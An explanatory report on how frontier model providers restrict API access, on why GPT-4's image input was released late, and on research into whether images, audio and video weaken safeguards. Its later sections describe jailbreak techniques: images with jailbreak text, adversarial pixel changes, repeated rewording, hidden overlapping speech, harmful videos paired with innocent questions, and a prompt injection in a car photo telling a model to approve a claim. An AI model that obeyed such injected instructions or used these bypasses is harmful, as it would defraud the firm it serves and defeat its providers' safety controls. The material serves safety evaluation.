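# Tiered Access and Restrictions on Image, Audio and Other Inputs in Frontier Model APIs

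## What can a provider restrict when it sells a model through an API?

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer or continue the text they receive. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build frontier models (the most capable at a given time) usually sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Because every request passes through the API, the provider can set different terms for different customers, a practice commonly called tiered access. It may give some customers a stronger model or a higher usage limit, or accept text from everyone but images or audio from only a few.

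### What happens in a call

A customer's software sends the provider an input, the name of a model, and a secret key that identifies the account. The provider's servers use the key to check that the account may use that model and is within its limits. They then split the input into tokens, the units of text (often part of a word) that models read and write. The model produces an answer token by token, the servers send it back, and the customer pays for both input and output tokens. Two properties of the model limit what a request can contain. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account in one request, and the modalities are the types of input and output it handles, such as text, images, audio or video.

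The provider can also use safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it. A separate model called a classifier can check requests or answers and block the ones it flags, and staff or software may monitor an account for suspicious patterns over weeks. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) treats safeguards as an attribute of the whole system because a model alone lacks the context to judge whether a request is dangerous.

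What a provider can restrict depends on where the model runs. A provider that runs the model itself can see what customers ask, limit how much they ask, change the rules quickly, and close accounts. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download the model and run it on other machines, and the provider loses these powers over every copy. The download doesn't include the safeguards that the provider runs outside the model, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to remove the safeguards built into it.

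### Five restrictions and one customer

Suppose a firm that handles car-insurance claims wants a model to read each claim and draft a decision. A claim includes photographs of the damage, a recorded phone call and sometimes a very long file of policies and letters. The provider can vary five things for this customer: who may connect, which model they get, which modalities they may send or receive, how much they may use, and which safeguards apply.

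A provider can restrict the countries from which customers use its API. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and territories, which includes Austria, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the service from anywhere else. If the firm opened a branch in an unlisted country and used the API there, it could lose access to its account.

The provider also partly decides which model a customer can use. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 to ordinary customers, such as the Viennese firm. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a second model, Claude Mythos 5.1, has the same capabilities, but only participants in a closed programme, Project Glasswing, can use it.

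In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's flagship model, listed text and images as inputs, text as the only output, and audio and video as unsupported. The table of modalities in AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows the same pattern, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input with text output for all the company's current models. A firm that wants one of these models to analyze a phone call must first run the call through a separate transcription service, which loses whatever the caller's tone of voice might have revealed. A model may lack a modality because the provider withholds it or because the developer never trained the model for it, and a bare "not supported" does not show which.

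A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens the firm can send per minute or per day. OpenAI sets its limits by usage tier and moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they send more requests and spend more money. GPT-6 Astra has no free tier. On Tier 1 the firm can send 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute; on Tier 5 it can send 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens. A claim file of 300,000 tokens would fit easily in the context window of 1,050,000, but the firm could submit only one such file a minute on Tier 1, compared with 133 on Tier 5. Price also limits use. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and doubles that rate for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, so reading this file would cost $6.00, while a file of 270,000 tokens would cost $2.70.

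The fifth restriction, on which requests the model will answer, may go unnoticed until the firm receives an unusual claim. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the page for the earlier version, says that Fable 5 includes classifiers that can decline requests and that Mythos 5 does not. It advises customers to plan for refusals, including by retrying on another Claude model. If a claim depended on whether a thief had broken into a car's electronics, the firm might ask how such a break-in works and be refused. A vetted security company might get an answer through a trusted access programme, which gives approved users fewer safeguards in a field such as cybersecurity. Providers can also vary the record-keeping. OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention only to eligible API customers whom it approves, and does not store their requests and answers under that arrangement.

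### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI adopted this arrangement after experimenting with giving a model away gradually. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company published a much smaller version instead.

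A staged release followed. This usually means opening a model or feature to successively larger groups, but here the stages were mostly model sizes. The public got a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. (The first announcements gave slightly lower counts.) Meanwhile, four universities and institutes with early access to the larger versions studied misuse, detection and bias. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported minimal evidence of misuse over the nine months. People discussed misuse on public forums, but almost none of them seemed able to carry it out.

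That result is hard to interpret. The same authors conceded that monitoring public forums would probably miss a government or a competent criminal group. The delay also gave OpenAI only partial control over access, since students at two universities had replicated GPT-2 independently and one group had published its version. OpenAI had expected such replications and hoped only to limit who could publish first and to give others time to discuss the consequences. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI completed its schedule anyway so that there would be one full test case of a staged release.

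When OpenAI introduced its API for GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold access. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for preferring an API to open release: sales would fund research, few organisations could have run such large models, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access later, which no one can do with a published model. The API began as a private beta, limited to approved customers and uses. Developers had to pass a review before an application could go live. The review covered, among other things, how open-ended the application was and who would use it. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access, far more than it had admitted, as OpenAI (2020) noted when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

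OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021 and credited progress on safeguards, such as models that followed instructions better and a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). It still prohibited some uses, including adult content, saying that its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones. Developers in some countries, among them Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not use the model, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

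After its first two years of running the API, OpenAI concluded that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI is describing its own product, so its account deserves some caution. If the account is right, it supports the third reason from 2020, because a provider that cannot predict abuses has good reason to want rules it can change.

### The case for keeping the weights, and its price

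Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this practice into a general argument. Structured access means giving people controlled use of a model without giving them the model itself. Shevlane treats a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does useful work. Publishing a model gives people both. Through an API, a provider can let people use the tool in limited ways while withholding the file.

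Shevlane thinks developers usually can't get the same effect by publishing a model with the dangerous part left out, because no amount of technical knowledge enables only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot. He sees a similar problem with GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at writing fake news because they were worse at writing in general. He therefore classes that release as selective disclosure, not structured access.

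Structured access needs two sets of controls. The first set, use controls, governs who may use the model and for what. Some of these are built into the software, and others are procedures, such as vetting a customer who wants a model for medical diagnosis. The second set, controls on modification and reproduction, keeps users from removing the use controls or building a copy of the model without them. Developers can apply both sets to software on a user's own machine, but they work much better when the model stays on the developer's servers.

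An obvious objection to restricting access through an API is that it gives a great deal of power to the developer, which also has a product to sell. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that publishing a model does not spread power in the way people often assume, because each user can do as they like with the technology but has no say over what others do with it. The second point seems right as far as it goes, but the first is a proposal, and the objection stands wherever nobody outside the company has a say. Shevlane also admits that API access limits research, since outsiders cannot freely inspect or modify the model, and he suggests that developers partly make up for this by running approved researchers' tools on their behalf.

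Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, is less inclined to favor one form of release. She describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (the public uses the model through a website or app), API access, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. More open releases make auditing and research easier for outsiders and leave power over the system less concentrated, but they also weaken the developer's control. API access is near the middle. It allows more research than a website does, and the provider can still track users and enforce limits, but outsiders can do only what the interface permits. Staged release differs from the other levels because it describes a schedule rather than a form of access. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages in 2019 and has been downloadable ever since.

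Cost also changes the comparison, though neither account covers it in much detail. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the means to use it). It estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, required at least $200,000 of graphics processors, before the cost of servers. The firm in Vienna would not buy those. It would pay a host by the token and so still use the model through an API, but it could choose its host and switch to another without changing models. For a small customer, that freedom may be most of the practical benefit of open weights.

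### Four motives

Providers have at least four motives for restricting access, and it is often unclear which one explains a particular restriction. The motive they stress most in public is preventing misuse. They also have to ration computing capacity, because processors are scarce and one heavy customer can slow the service for the rest. A third motive is to prevent copying, because a rival can ask a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Finally, providers have to comply with the law, which may forbid sales to certain countries or the generation of certain material.

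A single restriction can serve several purposes. Solaiman describes rate limits as a popular defence against attacks and harmful output, and as a way to keep the underlying machines from overloading. Shevlane recommends quotas to guard against copying. A provider that announces a rate limit as a safety measure may sincerely want it for safety and also want it to prevent overloading and copying.

The motive for a restriction can be inferred from what would lift it. A capacity limit should ease when new processors arrive or the customer pays more, whereas a limit against misuse should ease when the provider has checked the customer or improved its safeguards. The usage tiers for GPT-6 Astra look mainly like rationing, since they rise with spending and a well-funded abuser could pay to move up. A legal restriction should match what the law requires. The 2021 list of excluded countries does so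 only in part. The United States had broad embargoes against Cuba and Iran but not Russia, so sanctions alone do not explain why Russian developers could not sign up.

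## Why was GPT-4's image input released later than its text input?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the model could read both text and images, but almost every customer could send it only text. ChatGPT subscribers could not upload images until late September, and most developers using the API had to wait until November. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) states that the model's training, on images as well as text, finished in 2022, so the model itself was not the obstacle. The system card is OpenAI's published report on the tests, risks and safeguards for GPT-4 with image input, which it called GPT-4V.

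### What OpenAI restricted at launch

OpenAI limited access to both text and image input in March, but for different reasons. The terms below come from its launch announcement, and the safety reason for restricting images comes from a press briefing the same day.

| Feature | Terms on 14 March 2023 | OpenAI's stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT | Plus subscribers only, with a usage cap | It expected to be "severely capacity constrained" | Capacity |
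| GPT-4 in the API | Waiting list, then 200 requests and 40,000 tokens a minute by default | It wanted to balance capacity with demand | Capacity |
| Context window | 8,192 tokens, with limited access to a 32,768-token version | It was still improving quality on long inputs, and capacity set the pace of admission | Capacity and quality |
| Image input | One partner | It wanted to understand the risks of abuse first | Safety |

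The Decoder (2023) reported that ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month. Long inputs take more computation, and OpenAI charged twice as much per token for the version with the longer context window, which held about 50 pages of text.

OpenAI barely explained the restriction on images in its announcement. It wrote that it was working with a single partner to prepare the feature for wider availability. According to AIwire's *GPT-4 Has Arrived*, the partner was Be My Eyes, a mobile app that connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers by video call.

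Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Washington Post that the company had held the feature back to understand its risks better. For example, she said, the model might be able to identify the people in a photograph of a large group, which someone could use for mass surveillance. A spokesman added that OpenAI planned safeguards against recognising private individuals. Both remarks appear in Basic Income Today's *GPT-4 has arrived. It will blow ChatGPT out of the water*, a repost of the newspaper's article.

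In June, a different explanation appeared in notes published by Raza Habib, one of about 20 developers who had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in London in May. According to the notes, OpenAI had too few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models, to offer images to everyone until more came online. Altman expected that to happen in 2024. He blamed the same shortage for the slow rollout of the 32,768-token version. *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) reported that Habib took the notes down at OpenAI's request, but Readwise has a copy, titled *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*.

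This evidence is second-hand, and neither Habib nor OpenAI immediately answered Fortune's questions about it. But asking for the notes to be removed is not the same as denying their contents, and the shortage described in them is consistent with OpenAI's warnings at launch. If Habib's account is right, OpenAI gave the public a safety reason and its developers a capacity reason for the same delay, though both reasons could be true.

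### From 200 testers to every paying developer

Be My Eyes began its pilot in March 2023 with a group that grew to nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. They photographed whatever they wanted to know about, and the model described it and answered follow-up questions. The group had run more than 7,000 sessions by 6 July, according to *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (Buckley, 2024), a speech the company's chief executive gave that day to a convention of blind people. Testers had used the tool to read subway maps and electronic schematics, and to find the vegetarian option on a menu.

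They also found that the model sometimes invented details and stated them with confidence. It told one tester that a menu included a dish it did not list, and it said that the cane used by Buckley's colleague had a red tip when it did not. OpenAI reported that such errors became rarer and less severe during the pilot, but the system card gives no error rates from the pilot. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and kept its human volunteers available for anyone who wanted to check an answer. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

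OpenAI also ran a separate three-month alpha trial with over a thousand testers. It analysed samples of their traffic from July and August to learn how people used the model to identify someone, get medical advice or solve a CAPTCHA, the distorted text or puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. About 20% of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image, a category that included "who is this?". OpenAI published no figures for the three risky uses, which is a pity because laboratory tests cannot supply data on real requests.

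Access had expanded beyond one partner well before the official release. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was giving the feature to some users of its Bing chatbot. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, found it in his version in June without being notified, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald republished in July.

OpenAI began releasing image input in ChatGPT on 25 September 2023. In *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), it promised the feature to Plus and Enterprise customers within two weeks and to developers "soon after". It argued that gradual release gave it time to improve the tools and refine its safeguards. It published the system card the same day. Be My Eyes opened its tool to existing iPhone users that week and to Android users from 4 December, according to its post *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) and a later update to that post.

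Developers had all been able to use GPT-4 for text since July, but they got image input in November, through a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and cheaper version of the model. OpenAI charged $0.00765 to read an image of 1,080 by 1,080 pixels, so the insurance firm in Vienna could now have sent a photograph of a dented door for less than a cent.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI measured how often the model refused risky requests and how often it chose the right answer from five options. OpenAI also hired outside experts as red teamers, who try to provoke failures in a system. Their findings are examples and do not show how often a failure occurs.

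To test whether the model would identify people, OpenAI used public collections of celebrity photographs, pictures of members of Congress, and photographs of employees, who stood in for less public people. After safety training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and its accuracy fell to 0%. These figures measure the safeguard rather than the model's ability to recognise faces without it, which OpenAI examined separately by asking the model to pick out a person from a reference image and to name prominent people from a single picture. Agarwal said in July that the model recognised mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, and that it recognised Altman's face but not those of others at the company.

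OpenAI tested how accurately the model judged gender, age and race in public sets of face photographs, to see whether it did worse for some groups. It reported similar accuracy across the three traits, but acknowledged that a tool could still harm some groups more than others even if it was equally accurate for all of them. It trained the model to refuse most questions about these traits. It also trained it to refuse requests for what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that nothing in the picture justifies, such as which of two people is more dangerous or what job a woman has. Early versions made such guesses. When a red teamer asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her weight. After further training, it refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's tests.

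OpenAI tested the model on public sets of street images and CAPTCHAs. OpenAI found that the model usually could not locate a photograph more precisely than the city, so finding a person's exact location with the model alone would be hard. The system card gives no success rate for either task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, got the model to decode a CAPTCHA. Its response gave both hidden words and included a statement that CAPTCHAs are meant to keep out bots like it.

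**Medicine and chemistry.** Medically trained red teamers found that the model could answer a question about a scan correctly one time and wrongly another. It also confused left and right. Scans conventionally show the patient as if facing the viewer, so the right side of the image is the left side of the body. Mixing these up could direct treatment to the wrong side. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function. In chemistry, the model misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their molecules. It also gave instructions for making a dangerous synthetic opioid, though they contained errors that made them less useful.

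Much of the protection OpenAI had built into GPT-4 against harmful requests worked on text, so putting the same request in an image could get past it. OpenAI tested this with screenshots of known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. In another set of tests, it replaced up to two words in a harmful request with pictures, such as a photograph of a knife in place of the word "kill".

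OpenAI added two safeguards against these attacks. It trained the model on requests in which pictures replaced words. GPT-4 helped produce these requests, and human reviewers checked them. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI also used software to extract text from uploaded images, then scored that text for harmful content. With both safeguards, the system met OpenAI's internal target of refusing 100% of a set of forbidden requests presented as screenshots.

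The perfect score deserves some caution because OpenAI built both the attacks and the defence, and because the extraction software detects only text. A request made through drawings or photographs would get past the software, leaving only the model's own training, which scored 97.2%, to stop it.

OpenAI listed many other errors that remained at launch. The model usually refused when a user named a famous hate group, but it might write a poem praising a less familiar one if shown the group's symbol. It recognised the historical meaning of the Templar cross but not that American hate groups had adopted it. It merged neighbouring labels in scientific diagrams. When a red teamer showed it several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. It also read non-Roman scripts poorly, and OpenAI advised people not to use it to transcribe them.

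### The dispute over describing faces

Blind users, who had the most to gain from image input, were the first to complain about its safeguards. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, had used the tool to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom. Then the app stopped describing faces to him and displayed a message that it had obscured them for privacy. The same thing happened to Buckley on stage in July. He photographed the president of the organisation hosting him, and the model described the man's suit and tie, but the system had blurred his face. Buckley asked how a blind person was supposed to use such a tool for social media or family holiday cards.

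OpenAI blurred faces partly because a tool that recognised them could have put the company in legal trouble. Illinois and some European jurisdictions require companies to get consent before using biometric data such as a faceprint. OpenAI also worried that the model would comment on someone's gender or emotional state, or give the wrong name to a person who was only slightly famous. Microsoft took a similar step in Bing, which showed users a message that a "privacy blur" was hiding faces.

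Blurring faces keeps a model from identifying people by them, but also from describing facial features or expressions, such as a smile. In a September forum post on AppleVis (2023), a site for blind users of Apple products, one man wrote that Bing had refused to describe a photograph of himself smiling. Two days earlier, Be My Eyes' tool had described the same photograph perfectly.

Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), published that month, based the company's case on this distinction. The company accepted that identifying people raised difficult legal questions that would take time to settle, and asked only for basic descriptions, which would let blind people check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs. It argued that sighted people get the same information by looking around. Buckley had told his audience in July that they would probably have to lobby regulators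 for it.

A week later, OpenAI largely agreed, writing in the system card that it was designing safeguards that would let the Be My Eyes product describe people's faces without naming them. It hoped to eventually find a way for blind users to identify people as well. It kept stricter limits on what the model could say about people for ChatGPT's general users.

That reply answers the main complaint, and it seems right to treat a beard or a smile differently from a name. But a person's approximate age is also an ordinary part of a description, and it was one of the sensitive traits that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to discuss. Giving blind users what a sighted person sees would therefore require looser rules for them than for everyone else. OpenAI raised but left open the question of whether blind people should receive special consideration on these matters.

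### How much of the delay do the tests explain?

The strongest published evidence for the delay comes from tests of harmful requests placed in images. OpenAI had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before launch, but filters that look for suspicious text cannot read a screenshot. Releasing image input in March without new protection would have let users bypass some of that work. OpenAI reported that refusals improved significantly between an early version and the one it launched.

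Facial recognition was also a good reason for delay, although Agarwal's example from March was not the best argument for it. A model that recognised mostly celebrities could not have named many strangers in a crowd. The greater danger was probably that a user could supply a photograph of someone and ask the model to find the same face in other pictures, which it could do without identifying the person. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such comparisons. According to Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*, the public version would not indicate whether two images showed the same person, and it refused to name even famous people.

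Some of the other risks do little to explain the wait. OpenAI described CAPTCHA-solving as a security concern but listed no safeguard against it. The medical errors remained when the feature launched, and OpenAI dealt with them by telling people not to rely on the model. Testing was still useful because OpenAI had to know about the errors to warn people. OpenAI also judged that images did not meaningfully change what the model could do in areas such as biological or nuclear weapons.

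The tests also can't show how long the delay needed to be. Six months passed between the first outside access and the ChatGPT release, about as long as OpenAI had spent on safety work before launching the text version, so safety work could plausibly have set the schedule. But apart from the 100% target for screenshots, the system card lists no result that the model had to reach before release. Nor does it give a reason why early access to images began only in March 2023, although training had ended the year before. OpenAI may have needed the intervening months to prepare the text version, or it may have wanted to sell text first.

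The extra wait for developers is even harder to explain on safety grounds. By late September OpenAI had judged the model safe enough for ChatGPT subscribers, and it published no further tests of image input when it added the feature to the API in November. It might have wanted to watch ordinary users first, since it does not control the purpose of the products developers build. A shortage of capacity is at least as likely an explanation. On the day OpenAI opened image input to developers, it also doubled the tokens-per-minute limit for paying GPT-4 customers and offered a 128,000-token context window at a lower price, which suggests that the shortage had eased.

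The November price gives a rough idea of how much computing capacity images needed. OpenAI charged as much to read the 1,080-pixel image as to read 765 tokens of text, or a little over a page. Prices need not follow costs, and GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper to use than the model OpenAI had launched in March, but a single image does not seem to have required an unusual amount of computing. If images threatened to overwhelm OpenAI's processors, it was probably because so many people would send them. Competition may also have affected the timing. The Decoder had suggested that Google could get ahead on images while OpenAI waited for chips, and OpenAI released the feature sooner than Altman had reportedly predicted.

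The lifting of the restriction does not show whether limited capacity or safety concerns mattered more, because capacity and safeguards seem to have improved over the same months. The rules that stayed in place are easier to interpret. A shortage of processors cannot explain why ChatGPT subscribers who could upload a photograph in October 2023 still could not get the model to name the person in it, even if they were willing to pay more.

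## Do images, audio and video weaken a model's safeguards?

The screenshot problem that OpenAI found in GPT-4 could be part of a wider one. Developers have mostly used written examples to train models to refuse requests, so recordings, video and mixtures of media might also get past safeguards.

Recent tests suggest that images, audio and video weaken a model's safeguards mainly when the harm lies in something other than words, such as what a video shows or who is speaking. Models do much worse in those cases, but the leading commercial ones refuse harmful requests about as often when the words are spoken or shown in an image as when they are typed.

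### From pixels to refusals

A language model converts each token of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes its answer from those vectors. To let a model take images, developers usually add a vision encoder, which divides the picture into patches and turns them into vectors the model can process. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) explains that some models receive these vectors directly, alongside the user's text. For sound, a separate program can transcribe the recording into ordinary text for the model, or an audio encoder can convert it into vectors, which may preserve the speaker's tone and background noise.

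Refusal training teaches a model to react to the patterns that harmful text produces inside it. A picture may give the model enough information to answer a question without producing those patterns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for evidence of this inside ten open-weight models. To find the neurons (individual computing units) that cause refusal, they set each candidate to its average level on harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to refuse. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total. Suppressing these together lowered refusal of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons in any model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect.

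This doesn't show that the models ignore images, because a search for individual neurons would miss a danger signal spread thinly across thousands of them. Further analysis by Li and colleagues suggests that the signal from images is spread this way. Still, the result fits how the models behaved. The researchers gave each model 472 harmful requests in several forms. The table shows how often six of the ten models refused. In the last two columns, the user typed only a neutral question, and the harmful subject appeared only in the image.

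| Model | Typed request, no image | Request written in the image | Picture of the harmful subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning variant | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, reasoning model | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

Most of the models refused requests written in an image nearly as often as typed ones, presumably because they read the words and treated them as text. Pictures without words got past them more often. Gemma 4 and GLM-4.1V, which their developers describe as natively multimodal, still showed this gap, so training on images and text together did not reliably close it.

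The picture column probably overstates the danger. A picture can be ambiguous, and a model that misses its harmful meaning may give a harmless answer. Some models also avoid harm without refusing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants on first-person video and sound, found that Meta's Muse Spark tended to warn users and suggest safer alternatives. The ten models also ran without the filters a provider can add outside the model. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle several modalities, none of the open models showed a working safety filter, while the commercial systems blocked some requests and refused others in words.

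### The attacks of 2023

The early concern was about a different attack, the adversarial example, which is an input with small, calculated changes that make a model misbehave. Such changes are hard to find in text, because an attacker can only swap one token for another, and each swap changes the input abruptly. Pixel colours can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which adjustments would make a forbidden answer slightly more likely and improve the image in small steps. A 1,080 by 1,080 pixel image has about 3.5 million colour values to adjust.

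*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) reports an attack of this kind on MiniGPT-4, an open-weight chatbot. The researchers changed each colour value in an image by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. They tuned the image only to elicit insults against three groups of people, but with it in the prompt, the model also obeyed a wide range of other harmful instructions that it usually refused.

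Customers of a closed API don't have the weights, so they would have to develop the image on an open model and hope it also worked on the closed one. The 2023 attack transferred among the three open models in the study. But *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which covered more than 40 models, found such transfer very hard to achieve. It partly worked between models that started from identical weights and had similar training. Text attacks had transferred more easily, including to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Images give an attacker more room to search, but a provider removes much of that advantage by keeping its weights private.

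### The same words, typed, shown and spoken

A simpler test is to send a model the same harmful request in different media. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 requests and six models, showing the text as an image, having software read it aloud, and combining the two into a video. Models refused between 90% and 99% of the time in every combination of model and medium but one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of typed requests and 96% of those in images. Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% of typed requests, 96% in images, 95% in audio and 92% or 93% in video, depending on how the researchers packaged it. The exception was GPT-4o, which refused 96% of typed requests but only 71% of those in images. However, it never fully complied with an image request, and the researchers did not count empty or unusable responses as refusals.

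Rewording a request repeatedly mattered much more than the medium. Single typed requests succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an automated attacker could reword a typed request up to ten times, it got full compliance on 46% and 93% of requests, respectively. In 24 comparisons using two other attack methods, switching between media during a conversation never produced a reliable increase in success, and text alone did better in six.

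Human attackers got similar results. At Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI, 26 red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text-only and half combining text with an image. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave these prompts to four commercial models and had people rate the answers without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-5 produced harmful content for 27.4% of the prompts with images and 26.2% of the text-only ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 19% and 20%. Mistral's Pixtral Large was more vulnerable to text, producing harmful content for 60% of the text-only prompts and 50% of those with images.

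The design of this test may make images look safer than they are. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) used the same prompts on four earlier models and listed how the red teamers had built them. In 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the typed text contained the harmful words and the picture was harmless. Only 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless words. GPT-5's similar results on text and image prompts therefore mainly show that adding a picture to a harmful typed request does little to help an attacker.

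Studies of speech disagree more. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey, concluded that models often accept requests in speech that they can refuse in text. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) found that models behaved very similarly with text and audio, though GPT-4o was somewhat stricter about audio. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found modest differences that depended on the model. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to speech, while Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text.

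The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. *AHELM* (2025) tested many models on recordings of jailbreaks. GPT-4o Audio refused 99.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.9%. The recordings came from a published attack on GPT-4o, and OpenAI may have fixed that weakness. The Gemini models might also have done badly on typed versions of the same jailbreaks. GPT-4o Audio is better compared with two older-style systems that first transcribed the recordings and then gave the text to GPT-4o. Both refused 98.9%, so for harm expressed in words, transcription protected the model about as well as direct audio input did.

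By 2026, the better audio models had largely closed the gap between speech and text for direct harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models matched text and speech in English and Chinese. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests typed in English and 92.1% of clearly spoken ones. The benchmark also tested whether models would avoid repeating secrets contained in a request, such as an account number or a password-like key. Here Gemini-3-Pro did much worse in speech, repeating 81.2% of the secrets when speakers varied and there was background noise, compared with 23.9% in text. Reading users' own account numbers back to them is a fairly mild failure, but the increase shows that a model can often break a rule in speech that it usually follows in text.

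### When the harm is not in the words

Video produced the clearest failures. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 5,020 videos. The models gave harmful answers 35.8% of the time when harmful videos came with openly harmful questions. With innocent-sounding questions on the same topic, the rate rose to 48.3%, and refusals fell from 53% to 14%. In every model, one of these combinations produced harmful answers more often than text alone.

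The models usually recognized what the videos showed, choosing the right labels 91% of the time on average, but the most accurate model still gave harmful answers to 49.1% of the innocent-sounding questions. Commercial models had a similar weakness a year earlier. In *Video-SafetyBench* (2025), changing harmful questions to innocent-sounding ones raised the attack success rate from 28.9% to 64.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 25.4% to 78.3% for Qwen-VL-Max. Newer commercial models may do better, but MUSE cannot show whether they do because its videos only presented written requests in another form.

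A model can also seem safe because it fails to understand a complicated input, which *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) warns can distort test results. In one of its examples, the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused a typed request, gave a vague but harmless answer when part of the request came in an image, and complied when the request combined an image, speech and text. If poor understanding protects some models today, models that understand more could be less safe unless their safeguards improve too.

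A speaker's voice may signal that a spoken request is risky. In the VoxSafeBench tests, Wang and colleagues used a child's voice to ask for things that would be fine for an adult, such as how to use a power drill. GPT-4o Audio answered every request as if an adult had asked. Gemini-3-Pro acknowledged the child in 39.5% of its answers. When the researchers typed the requests and added "The speaker is a child", the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. People who checked the recordings recognised a child's voice in 98.5% of them, so the cue was audible.

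This is a real failure, but it's a poor argument for withholding audio, because a child who types the question gives the model even less reason for caution. Audio creates a new danger when it lets someone conceal a request, for instance by playing a harmful request behind a harmless one. In VoxSafeBench, at least 46.8% of every model's unsafe answers to overlapping speech were responses to requests the same model had handled safely when it heard them alone. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figure was 62%.

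### Hidden instructions and agents

The attacks described so far come from the user, but in a prompt injection someone else targets the user by putting instructions in material that the model will read. Suppose a claimant sends the Viennese insurance firm a photograph of a damaged car, and a notice in the car's window contains an instruction to approve the claim. If the model follows that instruction, the firm loses money even though its own request was harmless.

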